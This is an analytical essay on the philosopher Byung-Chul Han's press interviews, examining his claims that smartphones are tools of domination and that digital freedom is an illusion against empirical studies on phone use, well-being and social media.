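# Byung-Chul Han's interviews on smartphones, artificial intelligence and digital domination

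## Who Byung-Chul Han is and how he gives interviews

Byung-Chul Han is a philosopher and cultural critic who grew up in Seoul, made his career in Germany and writes in German. He writes about life and work under present-day capitalism, especially the exhaustion and loneliness he blames on it. He reaches readers outside universities through very short books and press interviews. In the interviews, he calls the smartphone a tool of domination and online freedom an illusion, and denies that artificial intelligence thinks.

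Han was born in 1959 and first studied metallurgy. At 22 he left for Germany, where the technical university at Clausthal-Zellerfeld had admitted him to continue the subject, though he had no intention of doing so. He told the Spanish journalist Alfonso Armada in *Nos sentimos libres mientras nos explotamos a nosotros mismos* (2015) that he lied to his parents because they would not have let him go, and that he arrived unable to speak or read German. He went on to study philosophy in Freiburg and German literature and theology in Munich. In El Mundo's *El ocio se ha convertido en un insufrible no hacer nada* (2019), he says he chose philosophy because he read too slowly for literature. He took his doctorate at Freiburg in 1994 with a dissertation on Martin Heidegger, taught in Basel and Karlsruhe, and was a professor at the Berlin University of the Arts from 2012 to 2017. He shares few personal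 details, and the press sometimes gets them wrong. La Nación's *No hay lazo social más fuerte que el respeto* (2025) gives his age as 69, which does not fit a birth in 1959.

Han had written more than 20 books by 2025, which AP's *Philosopher Byung-Chul Han wins Spain's Princess of Asturias prize for humanities* (2025) calls "slim and accessible volumes". The best known, *The Burnout Society*, came out in German in 2010 and is about seventy pages long. It had sold more than 100,000 copies in Spain, Italy, Korea and Latin America combined, according to El País figures cited in Kyle Chayka's New Yorker article *The Internet's New Favorite Philosopher* (2024). Chayka also quotes the Spanish critic Alberto Olmos, who called Han a "wonderful DJ of philosophy" for the way he mixes other people's ideas. Han writes in German, but the magazine The Philosopher found more discussion of him on X in Portuguese,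 Spanish and Turkish than in German or English, which helps to explain why so many of the interviews appeared in Spanish newspapers. In his latest book, which is about respect, he recommends attention and courtesy as remedies for a lack of solidarity, Neus Tomàs reports in *El respeto, el antídoto de Byung-Chul Han ante tanta desvergüenza* (2026).

### Four terms

Much of what Han says to journalists relies on four terms. The first, "disciplinary society", comes from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who wrote about prisons, schools and barracks. It means a society kept in order by commands, prohibitions and supervised institutions. Han accepts this as a description of the past, but in ArtReview's *I Practise Philosophy as Art* (2021) he says that Foucault's analysis "can no longer explain our present".

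In Han's account, the "achievement society" came next, in which people drive themselves. Carles Geli's report for El País (2018) describes a shift from having to do things to being able to do them, which leaves people anxious about not doing everything they could and blaming themselves when they fail. John Picchione's overview *Byung-Chul Han* (2023) uses "achievement society", while ArtReview's translator wrote "meritocracy", presumably for the same German word, *Leistungsgesellschaft*. "Meritocracy" is an unfortunate choice because in English it means a society that hands out positions by merit, and Han is talking about the pressure people put on themselves.

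Han calls present-day capitalism the "neoliberal regime" and thinks it exploits freedom instead of suppressing it. His term overlaps with the usual sense of neoliberalism, a set of policies such as privatisation and deregulation, but is wider. Han told Armada that the International Monetary Fund "gave us money but stole our soul" when it lent to South Korea after the Asian financial crisis. He said that competition then grew fiercer, solidarity fell apart, and Koreans who failed blamed themselves instead of society. He thought Spain was going through the same process in its own debt crisis.

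"Psychopolitics", also the title of one of Han's books, is power that works on people's wishes and feelings instead of coercing their bodies. It works through flattery and invitations to share opinions and personal lives, where an older kind of power would have relied on orders to keep quiet.

### The interviews by date

Han was giving interviews about the internet by 2011, when Vera Tollmann questioned him for *The Terror of Positivity* (2011) in the art magazine springerin. The most recent of the major ones, for El País, took place in October 2025. Briefly's *A lot of people read me, but I'm not a millionaire*, a digest of the paper's English version, describes the conditions he set. The main interviews, with Tollmann's as the forerunner, are these:

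| Date | Outlet | Interviewer | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | springerin | Tollmann | Interview |
| February 2015 | ABC, later Revista de Occidente | Armada | Meeting in Berlin with an interpreter, completed by email |
| February 2018 | El País | Geli | Report around a lecture in Barcelona, arranged by theme |
| 2019 | El Mundo | Not named | Written questionnaire in German; 10 of 17 questions answered |
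| October 2021 | El País | Not named | Answers by email, in German |
| December 2021 | ArtReview | Gesine Borcherdt | Questions and answers, translated from German |
| October 2025 | El País | Not named | Conversation in a hotel room in Oviedo, handwritten notes only |

German papers have also interviewed him, including Die Zeit and the magazine of the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Han told Armada that Die Zeit, in its interview, had presented him as someone who can knock down, in a few words, whole structures of thought that hold up everyday life, so he saw no reason to write thick books. Six years later he repeated the description to Borcherdt and drew the same conclusion. In both cases, Han is the only source for what Die Zeit wrote.

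He also writes essays for newspapers and magazines, such as *The Tiredness Virus*, which The Nation published in April 2021. People who quote him online easily confuse these essays with his interviews. In an essay, he chooses the subject himself and nobody raises objections, so readers cannot see how he responds to them.

### How an interview with Han comes about

Armada wrote the fullest account of what it takes to interview Han. Han's Spanish publisher arranged the meeting, on a Saturday in November, at the Berlin café where Han usually sees journalists. The café was too noisy, so they moved to an empty Italian restaurant across the street. Elizabeth Rudolph interpreted between Spanish and German. Han declined to be photographed, saying there was too little light and there were already too many pictures of him online. After half an hour he looked at his watch, and eventually he suggested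 that Armada email the questions.

One moment in the two hours was unscripted. Armada asked whether philosophy was a literary genre or a scientific discipline. Han said it was neither, so Armada asked what it was. Han called that a very difficult question, looked out at the night for four minutes and tried an answer. The published text includes neither the question nor the answer. Armada had brought more than forty questions, which Han sifted himself, and about fifteen remain. Armada thinks Han knows he depends on the press to spread his ideas and wishes he didn't.

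By 2019 Han was no longer meeting the interviewer in person. He asked El Mundo for a written questionnaire in German, answered ten of the seventeen questions, merged some answers into others and left the rest. El Mundo guessed that he found the discarded questions too general (the meaning of culture) or too specific (his favourite television series). He did answer at length when asked why series are so popular, because he could treat that question philosophically.

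Geli's 2018 article, by contrast, draws on Han's visit to the Centre of Contemporary Culture in Barcelona and sorts his remarks under headings such as authenticity, big data and time. It leaves out most of the questions, and ellipses often appear where a step in his reasoning may have been. Asked whether revolt would mean leaving social networks or no longer sharing data, Han replies that people cannot refuse to hand data over, that a saw can also cut off heads, and that the system needs adjusting. Presumably he means that a tool's misuse is no reason to give it up, though the article doesn't say so.

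Han is less filtered in *Der Kapitalismus liebt die Stille nicht*, a German-language conversation at the Schaubühne, a Berlin theatre. He talks with the director Thomas Ostermeier and a third speaker about feeling and action on stage. At one point he picks up a remark Ostermeier has made about the crisis of today's theatre and raises it with him. Such exchanges are rare in the newspaper interviews.

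### Microphones, cameras and the Oviedo speech

Biographical notes on Han often repeat that he has always refused radio and television interviews. This may well be true, though he doesn't state such a rule in his answers to Armada, El Mundo or Borcherdt. He does not avoid cameras or audiences altogether. He appeared in Isabella Gresser's 2015 documentary *Fatigue Society: Byung-Chul Han in Seoul/Berlin* and, according to the publisher's sheet for Paidós' *La tonalidad del pensamiento* (2025), lectured in Porto and Lisbon in April 2023 and in Leipzig soon after.

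The clearest test came in October 2025, when he travelled to Asturias in northern Spain to collect the Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities. The award is worth 50,000 euros and is one of eight that the foundation gives each year. The jury praised his "extraordinary ability to communicate new ideas precisely and directly", as the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records. (Some web pages date the award to 2024; the foundation announced it in May 2025.)

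On the morning of Friday 24 October he received El País in his room at the Reconquista Hotel in Oviedo. He allowed the paper to take handwritten notes but not to record his voice. That evening, at the Campoamor Theatre, he read a speech in German before the Spanish royal family. It lasted about ten minutes, and the state broadcaster RTVE put it online as *Discurso de Byung-Chul Han, Premio Princesa de Comunicación y Humanidades* (2025). He compared himself with Socrates, whom Athens condemned to death for stirring up its citizens, and remarked that he was getting a beautiful prize for writings that had also irritated many people. During the visit he also gave a public talk at the Jovellanos Theatre in Gijón, with a moderator and a pianist, which the foundation announced as *Meeting with the public. A talk by Byung-Chul Han* (2025). After some hesitation he agreed to take questions from reporters,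 but only about his work, at an event the foundation titled *Press conference by Byung-Chul Han*.

Most of this fits the idea that Han minds being recorded while he improvises but not being filmed while he reads, though the press conference fits less well. He may also have had a simpler motive in the hotel room, since Briefly mentions that he spoke there about the decline of handwriting. Whatever his reason, the ban means that the 2025 answers rest on one journalist's notes of a conversation in German, with no recording to check if the wording is disputed.

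### Reading the answers

Han chose the words in his written answers, so it is fair to hold him to them more strictly than to a casual spoken remark. But he also reuses them. In 2015 he told Armada that he realises himself to death and optimises himself to death. In 2019 El Mundo printed the same pair of sentences with "we" in place of "I". His claim that self-exploitation is more efficient than exploitation by others, because a feeling of freedom comes with it, appears almost word for word in both the Armada and ArtReview interviews. Such repetition shows that Han stands by a claim, but it doesn't strengthen the case for it.

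Questions that Han does not want to answer tend to stay unanswered. El Mundo asked whether he used Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. He replied that he does not demonise digital media, which have "emancipatory potential", a useful concession that took a personal question to bring out. He then went on to Donald Trump, Immanuel Kant and the German census protests of the 1980s, and never said whether he had an account. An interviewer would have asked again in conversation, but the next question in the printed text is about something broader.

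Borcherdt pressed Han harder than most interviewers. She asked him about nostalgia, whether he was catastrophising, and whether his complaints about isolation applied only to certain groups, given that he was staying in Rome, where people still spend time on the streets and eat with friends. Han answered that there is "no difference between Rome, New York or Seoul" in this respect, and asked what the point of meeting was if people mostly look at their phones. He responded to the charge of catastrophising by saying that philosophy is "truth-speaking". He offered no figures and no cases that might count against him. The evidence in these interviews is thin partly because interviewers ask few follow-up questions, but also because of Han's method. He told Borcherdt that he writes for what he calls a haiku effect, in which he states that something is so and the statement is supposed to become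 evident to everyone.

Translation matters most for Han's most loaded terms. In ArtReview, he says that "authority" is complete when it masquerades as freedom. In El Mundo, he says that *dominación* (domination) passes itself off as freedom. The two sentences look like versions of one German original, but the difference is large for a thinker whose central charge is domination, because authority can be legitimate and domination, in ordinary English, cannot.

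Headlines make Han sound blunter still. El Mundo's reads, in English, "Leisure has become an unbearable doing-nothing". In the interview, the sentence goes on to call leisure an empty form of work, because Han is arguing that people have lost the ability to play now that work has absorbed it. Without that second half, the quotation sounds like a complaint about boredom. ArtReview took its title from the end of the conversation, where Han says that art and not philosophy will be the saviour, or that perhaps he practises philosophy as art. The editors dropped the "or" and presented the tentative alternative as a firm statement of belief.

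## The smartphone as a tool of domination

Han's case against the smartphone starts from the distinction between things and non-things in his book *Undinge* (2021, published in English as *Non-things*). He told ArtReview that year that things keep their form and give people a stable environment, as when "the same chair and the same table" lend continuity to a changeable life. Non-things are information and data, which hold attention only while they are new, so nobody can linger on them or grow attached to them. Han took the term from Vilém Flusser, a Prague-born media theorist. He also draws on the etymology of "object", which Chang Pérez (2024), in *La Tecnología Digital en la Filosofía de Byung-Chul Han*, traces to the Latin *obicere*, to throw against or to reproach. Data doesn't resist people the way things do.

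Han classes the smartphone as an infomat, an object that processes information, rather than as a thing, although it has weight and can break. Nowak (2026), in *„Czas rzeczy minął”. Byung-Chul Han o odrzeczowieniu świata*, explains that infomats also make decisions, and that cars and household fittings are now turning into them. Han still considers a watch with a dial a thing, since it shows the time and is also a piece of jewellery.

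Han moves from "infomat" to "informant", a device "monitoring and influencing us". The pun skips a step, since a pocket calculator processes information without sending it to anyone. The phone is an informant only if somebody receives its reports, and Han seldom says who.

### Workplace, confessional, informant

Han's charge of domination combines three complaints. He told El País in October 2021 that the smartphone is a digital workplace and a digital confessional, and that networked devices are informants that control and steer their owners.

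In *Non-things*, which Nowak quotes, Han writes that being constantly reachable is basically no different from servitude, and that the phone is a mobile labour camp in which people have locked themselves up. If a manager writes at ten in the evening and expects an answer, the employer is using the phone to extend its power over the employee past working hours. It is harder to say who dominates a freelancer who checks for messages at the same hour, unprompted. Han would say that this person is both master and servant. He told ArtReview that people today are servants "exploiting themselves without a master", and quoted Kafka's aphorism about an animal that seizes its master's whip and whips itself in order to become the master. A rule against late messages would help the employee but do little for the freelancer.

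Han compares the smartphone to a confessional in which users disclose themselves without being asked, seeking attention rather than forgiveness. A Catholic confesses to one priest, who must keep the secret and can grant absolution, whereas a user confesses to an audience that may or may not respond, on a platform whose owner keeps the record. Both the audience and the company have a hold on the user, because the audience rewards disclosure and the company decides what the audience sees. Han calls the "like" a digital "amen". The comparison fits the audience better than the person confessing, because a congregation says "amen" after somebody else has prayed. People tap "like" out of habit, and the platform stores it as a preference.

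The informant is the most literal of the three. Han extends the image from the phone to the smart home, which he calls a digital prison, and to the bed with sensors, which continues the surveillance during sleep. The companies that receive the data have power over their customers because they know far more about the customers than the customers know about them. "Prison" is the wrong word for this, since the residents can leave the house and unplug the bed. However, they can't easily find out what data the bed has sent and to whom.

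### Domination without anyone who dominates

Nowak objects that Han describes rituals disappearing and objects dissolving into information but never explains who or what causes this, and that the only oppressor Han names is the "neoliberal regime".

When the smartphone is described as an informant, it is easy to identify who holds the power. Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar known for her work on "surveillance capitalism", treats it as an economic logic that uses digital technology but is distinct from it. Chang Pérez points out that she ties this logic to particular algorithms in the products of companies such as Meta, Alphabet and Amazon. Once those companies are identified, "domination" has its ordinary meaning, because some people hold power over others who can do little to check it.

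The freelancer is still a difficult case. A freelancer who ignores evening messages may lose work to one who answers them, even if no client intended this. The pressure is real and could be called domination by a system, but "domination" then no longer refers to anyone who could be told to stop, and "compulsion" would describe the situation just as well. Han's claim is more convincing when a company or an employer applies the pressure than when people drive themselves, which is the case he cares about most.

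Han could also have said more about what separates the phone from older devices. When Borcherdt reminded him that people had made similar complaints about the printing press, newspapers and television, he defended his method and did not address the comparison, though it would have helped his case. A landline made people reachable, but only in one place and only for talk. Nowak's summary of Han adds that the smartphone's mobility gives its user a feeling of freedom, and that swiping away whatever is dull gives a feeling of power. Old television sets showed every household the same programme and collected nothing about the viewers. People write confessions in paper diaries too, but a diary stays in a drawer. Each thing Han complains about has some precedent, but the smartphone is new in combining them all in one object that people carry all day.

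By this comparison, a television that logs what its owners watch also belongs with the infomats, while a phone without internet access is close to a landline. A digital device counts as an infomat only if it sends out data about people and keeps prompting them to return.

### The rosary and the dentist's chair

Han told ArtReview that every technique of domination produces devotional objects, which "stabilise dominion". He compares the smartphone to a rosary, the string of beads that Catholics pass through their fingers to count their prayers. Both are small, stay in the hand and invite the same gesture over and over, and he calls tapping and swiping "almost a liturgical gesture". On this view, obedience can rest on habit, and nobody has to give an order if people act out their submission many times a day and find it soothing.

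Yet Han recommends rituals elsewhere in the same interview, saying that they stabilise life. He cites Blaise Pascal's advice that people who have lost their faith should go to mass and join in the prayers, because the outward motions will bring it back. So he can't object to the phone merely because it works like a rosary, though Pascal's advice does explain how a repeated gesture could change the person who makes it. His objection must be to what people learn from the gesture. Prayer directs attention to someone else, whereas swiping, in his account, trains people to expect that the world will be available on demand and that whatever doesn't interest them will go away.

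Han illustrates this attachment with a dental patient who clings to a phone during treatment, as a child once held its mother's hand. On a charitable reading, the patient is frightened and reaches for a device instead of a person. The phone gives the patient something to grip, but it can't squeeze back or provide company. Needing it at such a moment suggests that it has become more than a tool.

The example also allows a much more ordinary reading, that frightened people grip whatever is there. Before phones, they gripped the armrest. Han compares an adult with a child, but few adults ever brought their mothers to the dentist. The phone may even connect the patient to someone who cares, if a message from home is on the screen. The example also gives little support to the domination claim, because a patient who merely clutches a phone isn't working or confessing, and the grip provides little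 useful data. The scene shows attachment, which non-things are supposed to make impossible. "We can bond with objects, but not with information," Han told ArtReview. He could answer that the patient is attached to being connected and would swap the handset for a newer one without regret. That is plausible for most phones, but the dentist example is poor evidence for it.

### The Oviedo speech

Accepting his prize in Oviedo in October 2025, Han said that he was not against smartphones and was not a cultural pessimist. He called the phone a potentially very useful tool and said there would be no problem if people used it as an instrument. But he argued that the phone now uses people as its instruments, and that they are its products. La Nación also reports him saying that politics should control and regulate technological development instead of trailing after it.

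The speech is better read as a clarification than as a retreat from his 2021 description of the phone as a tool of repression, which mentioned no good use for it. He had already acknowledged good uses before 2021, in his saw comparison in Barcelona and his remark to El Mundo about emancipatory potential. He has kept to this position since the speech. In November 2026, when he received an honorary doctorate in Barcelona, he repeated almost word for word a warning from Oviedo that technology without political control and ethics can take on a monstrous form and enslave people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Filozof Byung-Chul Han'a İspanya'daki Ramon Llull Üniversitesince fahri doktora verildi*.

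If the phone can be a mere instrument, as Han's clarification implies, however, then it is not inherently an object of submission, and his comparison of it to a rosary describes how people use it now, not what it is. Users also cannot solve the problem by themselves, because a phone that sends out information about its owner does so however sensibly the owner behaves. This is presumably why Han turns to regulation. But regulators need to know whom to regulate, and in Oviedo he again described the phone itself as using people.

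### Do smartphones make people depressed?

Han has also said that smartphones make people depressed, a claim that is easier to test than his less direct account in ArtReview. There he says that the phone makes people lonely and that depression comes from the pressure to perform that they put on themselves.

The best test is a randomised trial in *PNAS Nexus*, *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on other devices. One group started at once, while the other waited two weeks and served as the comparison.

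Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Its score on a seven-point index of mental health, covering depression, anxiety and anger among other symptoms, rose from 4.58 to 5.22. The waiting group's score barely changed (4.45 to 4.49) until its own turn came, when it improved by a similar amount. With both groups pooled, the effect sizes (the average change divided by the spread of individual changes) were 0.56 for mental health, 0.45 for well-being and 0.23 for sustained attention, which the researchers measured with a computer task.

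The researchers add that the effect on depressive symptoms was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but warn that the samples differ. The comparison still unfairly favours the phone block, because drug trials normally test the drug against a placebo and this trial had no equivalent. The participants knew they were in a study of phones and well-being, and 83% were already keen to cut down on phone use.

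Only 119 participants, about a quarter, kept the block active for at least ten of the fourteen days. (McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* overstates this as "the full two weeks offline", since ten days were enough and laptops stayed connected.) Han could cite this as evidence of the smartphone's domination, because most participants wanted to use their phones less and 79% felt well able to, yet most failed. However, about 42% never signed up for the app, and everyone received the same payment regardless, so some of the failure was probably due to indifference or inconvenience.

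The detailed results support Han more than the headline figure does. With the internet blocked on their phones, people spent more time on offline activities such as meeting others and exercising. Their sense of social connection rose (0.29), and their feeling of self-control rose more (0.66). Time spent calling and texting did not change. Castelo and colleagues had in effect turned smartphones back into ordinary telephones, and people felt better, which suggests that the problem lies in the features a landline lacks.

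A study published the same month in The Lancet Regional Health – Europe seems to point the other way. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa et al., 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools, 20 of which did not allow recreational phone use during the school day. After adjustment, pupils at the restrictive schools scored 0.48 points lower on a well-being scale from 14 to 70 (95% confidence interval −2.05 to 1.06). This is no detectable difference, and the interval makes a benefit of three points, the smallest the researchers considered important, unlikely. Depression scores did not differ either.

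The school study doesn't contradict the trial, because pupils at schools that restricted phones used them about 40 minutes less in school but no less in total, either on weekdays or at weekends. Goodyear and colleagues also found that each extra hour of weekday phone use was associated with a well-being score about half a point lower and a depression score about half a point higher. That fits Han's claim, but unhappy teenagers may also use their phones more. In *Smartphone use and mental health*, a commentary on the study, Weiss and Bonell (2025) call the links "likely complex and bidirectional" and the evidence of cause weak. The PNAS Nexus trial came out ten days later and supplied some of the missing evidence, though for adults, not schoolchildren.

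*The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability* (Dale, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a further trial, with 111 university students, in which those who cut their phone use to under two hours a day reported better mental health than a control group. An older German experiment is harder to reconcile with Han's view, because it suggests that the amount of use matters more than the nature of the device. Its participants gave up their phones for a week, used them an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. Four months later, according to *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024), the benefits were stronger and steadier among those who had cut down than among those who had abstained.

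Han's sentence is too strong, but it has some basis. Heavy use of mobile internet probably worsens symptoms in many adults who already feel they use it too much. The trials can't show that phones cause clinical depression. Nor do any of these studies address who holds power over whom, since a phone could constantly monitor its users without making them unhappy.

### Chang Pérez's objection

Chang Pérez, in a master's thesis from the Industrial University of Santander in Colombia, argues that Han divides the world too neatly into analogue and digital and puts everything good on the analogue side. He thinks this division rests on a fallacy of composition, which attributes the properties of one part to the whole. He compares Han to someone who condemns all music because of the effects of reggaeton. Digital technology runs on algorithms that differ in purpose and design, and only some are meant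 to capture attention or profile people. He says a computer running a word processor is not an instrument of self-exploitation, and a Kindle is no more dangerous than the books stored on it.

Nowak grants that Han is right about the part of digital communication that manipulates, watches and exploits people, but disputes how widely the criticism applies. His objection succeeds against Han's sweeping statements. For example, he quotes Han's claim that all digital communication aims at entertainment, and responds that people also use the network for professional messages and specialist advice.

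The objection is less effective against the claim about phones. Reasoning from part to whole is sometimes sound. A house with one hidden microphone, for example, is bugged, whatever else is in it. The parts of a phone are also hard to separate in practice, since the word processor and the feed share a screen and the same notifications interrupt both. Even the Kindle is a weaker example than it looks, because it can send Amazon a record of how far its owner has read.

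Han concedes some value to digital technology in his interviews, although Chang Pérez also ranks him among the techno-pessimists on the grounds that nothing in his work does so. Han made one such concession to El Mundo five years before the thesis and a plainer one in Oviedo a year after it. These concessions narrow his claim to connected devices that report on their users and keep drawing them back, and the charge of composition does little to weaken that narrower claim.

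## Why Han calls digital freedom an illusion

Nearly everyone who carries a smartphone does so by choice, and Han thinks this choice is less free than it feels. He never sets out the argument in one place, but his statements from 2015 to 2025 add up to four steps:

1. Power that represses people provokes them to resist.
2. The neoliberal regime seduces people instead of repressing them.
3. It therefore meets no resistance.
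4. Domination is complete when it presents itself as freedom.

Han mostly leaves the first step of his argument unstated, but it lies behind his remark in Barcelona, reported by Geli, that there is nobody left to aim a revolution at because repression no longer comes from other people. He told Armada that power now works through liking instead of obedience, so people submit whenever they communicate, consume or press "like". In ArtReview's English text he calls the phone "a tool of repression", which contradicts this, so either Han or his translator was careless. In his Oviedo speech he called the unlimited individual freedom that neoliberalism offers an illusion. According to La Nación's report, he said that people think they are freer than ever while a despotic regime exploits that freedom.

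As it stands, the third step doesn't follow. Even if repression provokes resistance, other things can too. People also resist being cheated, for example, and cheating people is not the same as repressing them. Han gave Armada two further reasons. The first is that people don't notice what is happening to them. In Marx's account, work estranges workers from themselves, but people who believe they are realising themselves through work feel no estrangement. Han says that burnout begins with euphoria. The second reason is that neoliberalism isolates people and makes each of them an entrepreneur, and entrepreneurs do not form a revolutionary mass. These reasons are independent, since someone who sees the problem may still be unable to do anything about it alone.

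### Orwell, Huxley and Squid Game

Han regularly contrasts digital domination with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a police state watches people through telescreens and tortures dissenters. He told Armada that Orwell was not wrong but had described a world that is no longer ours. Orwell's state removes the word "freedom" from the language, while the "digital panopticon" makes constant use of freedom. (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.) In Barcelona, Han added that people in Orwell's novel knew they were dominated, but people today do not.

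Han finds Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* closer to the present. Huxley's state keeps its citizens docile with pleasure and a drug called soma, and hardly anyone wants to rebel.

Neither *Nineteen Eighty-Four* nor *Brave New World* fits Han's argument as neatly as he suggests. Orwell's Party leaves the proles, about 85% of the population, largely to beer, football and a lottery, so Orwell had already thought about rule by amusement. Huxley's Controllers know exactly what they are doing, and their state conditions its citizens from before birth. The regime Han describes has no Controllers, and he has to explain how people with ordinary upbringings become as contented as Huxley's citizens, when many smartphone users plainly are not.

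In his October 2021 answers to El País, Han also discussed *Squid Game*, the South Korean series in which people deep in debt play children's games for a fortune and the losers die. He took it as an extreme picture of capitalism and said that domination would be perfect if all of humanity did nothing but play. The plot fits his argument only in part, because the players are driven by need rather than seduced. After the first massacre they vote to go home, and most then return voluntarily, knowing what they are choosing. But their debts leave them no good alternative, and armed guards enforce the rules once they are inside.

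### Wanting to be different

Han thinks the desire to be authentic helps the regime. In Barcelona, he said that everyone wants to be different from everyone else, so people have to "produce" themselves, and that the system permits only "marketable differences". Geli's report omits a step in the argument, presumably that a difference earns attention online only in a form that strangers can recognise and compare.

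In *Between Critique and Determinism*, a review of Han's book *Infocracy* for the journal tripleC, Sánchez Lorda gives the example of #ThatGirl, a hashtag that began on TikTok. Women using it film themselves getting up early, exercising, eating a nutritious breakfast, following an expensive skin-care routine and writing in a notebook. Nobody orders them to do this, and each presents the routine as her own, yet the videos repeat the same elements.

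Zamora Bonilla (2022), in *El infierno de Byung-Chul Han*, replies that most people in history have had a monotonous set of options and lived among neighbours who shared nearly all their values. Roman cities offered the same baths and theatres from the Thames to the Euphrates. Han could answer that a villager who followed custom did not mistake it for self-expression. That would preserve his claim about illusion, but he would have to give up the idea that his "hell of the same" is new. Picchione adds that sameness is less complete than Han thinks, since the immigration policies of right-wing parties in rich countries still draw on fear of outsiders.

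### An employee who answers at night

Suppose an employee answers work messages at eleven at night although no manager has asked her to. She may be choosing freely, because she would rather clear her inbox now than find it full in the morning. She may be acting out of habit, against her better judgement. Or she may be under domination, if her colleagues also reply at night and whoever stops is passed over for promotion.

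She could say she feels free in all three cases, so it would be more useful to see how she responds if the firm's IT department offers to hold back her messages until eight in the morning. If she is choosing freely, she would decline. If she is fighting a habit, she would probably accept with relief. If she is afraid of falling behind, she would decline for herself but welcome a rule that held back everybody's messages. Her employer's records would help too. If colleagues who stopped replying at night did just as well, her fear is unfounded and "domination" is too strong a word.

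Han, however, has in mind an employee who would turn down both offers because she believes she is realising herself, and who breaks down a year later. On the day of the offer, she looks exactly like someone choosing freely. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to follow her over time, or remove the rankings that reward late replies and see whether she stayed enthusiastic. Han proposes no such test, so his description applies to anybody who likes their job.

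### What students would pay to leave TikTok

Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and two other economists made a similar pair of offers to students. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), published in the American Economic Review, they asked what TikTok and Instagram were worth to people who could quit by themselves or together. The study ran from July 2023 to April 2024 with more than 1,000 American college students, according to Bursztyn's trial registration (2025).

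Students stated how much money they would need to switch off an app for four weeks. The experimenters would later draw an amount at random, and a student could receive that offer only if her earlier answers implied that she would take it. Exaggerating therefore risked losing a deal she wanted. A lottery selected some students to deactivate their accounts for real. The researchers also asked about everyone leaving at once, meaning all participating students at the same university. Their policy summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages:

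| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Users leave after hearing that the others will be asked to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone leaves: value to users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves: value to users and non-users together | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The drop from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, because an app is worth less when fewer friends are on it. The change of sign in the third row is the important result, because it means that students who wanted money to leave TikTok alone would, on average, have paid to make it disappear from their campus. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence. By comparison, only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps.

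The answers are not perfectly consistent. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, perhaps because losing an app for good is a bigger step than giving it up for a month. The averages for Instagram are also small.

Even so, the experiment undermines a common argument against Han, that people must be better off with these apps because they use them. Zamora Bonilla makes a version of it when he says that losing a smartphone would distress us more than missing a newspaper distressed our grandfathers, and takes this as a sign of how much we value the information. The students' $55 would look like similar evidence if the economists had stopped there. A person can make a choice voluntarily and sensibly and still wish they had never faced it.

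But the students knew they would be better off if everyone left, like the employee who would welcome a rule for the whole office. This contradicts Han's claim in Barcelona that people are no longer even aware of being dominated. Seduction does not describe the students' situation well either. Among users who wished the app did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, and fewer mentioned addiction.

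The experiment doesn't show whether anybody dominates these students. The pressure comes from other students, who don't intend it. The companies profit from this pressure and can design their apps to increase it. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that college students aren't representative of all users.

### Censors, bans and an argument that can't lose

Han's claim that power now seduces instead of repressing has obvious counterexamples. In 2022 a Saudi appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over her tweets. Later rulings reduced the sentence.

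Han's best reply is to limit the claim to rich democracies. In a passage of *Infocracy* that Sánchez Lorda quotes, he says that the body has mostly escaped disciplinary power "at least in Western information capitalism". Elmore (2026), in *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?*, likewise reads him as saying that Foucault's institutions still exist but do less to shape how people live. The interviews usually omit this limit, and Han doesn't always observe it himself. In Barcelona he said that the Chinese state uses its data to decide on visas, and he cited this as a case of algorithms dominating people without their noticing, but someone who is refused a visa surely notices. The example also suggests that a platform can coax people into disclosing things that the state then uses against them, a possibility his contrast hides.

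The claim that the regime meets no resistance is harder to defend. In December 2025 Australia began requiring the major social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for companies that fail to take reasonable steps. Many schools have banned phones during the day, including most of those Goodyear and colleagues studied. Sánchez Lorda points to the Arab Spring, Occupy Wall Street and Spain's Indignados, movements that used the internet to organise against those in power.

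Han could answer that adults imposed the bans on children and have kept their own phones. He could add that he told Armada there would be no mass to "put an end to the system", which a minimum age hardly does. Both points are fair, but they weaken his claim from "no resistance" to "no revolution", which is much less surprising. The Bursztyn experiment also suggests why people who can't put down their own phones might vote for a ban. A rule for everybody removes the fear of missing out, which no individual can do alone. Han's appeals for political control of technology make sense only if that kind of resistance is possible.

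The last step, that domination is complete when it looks like freedom, faces a different objection, which is that no evidence seems able to count against it. Han's argument can treat people feeling unfree as confirmation and people feeling free as a sign of the illusion. In Oviedo he described both feelings, telling the audience that people believe their freedom is growing but also vaguely sense that they are not free and drag themselves from one addiction to another.

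The best defence of Han's thesis is that feeling free was never good evidence that someone is or isn't free. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room, where he wakes up in company he enjoys and is glad to stay. His contentment doesn't make him free to leave, and anyone can check by trying the door. Han's thesis can be tested in the same way if he says which constraints correspond to the locked door. The economists found one such constraint, though the people it affects already know about it.

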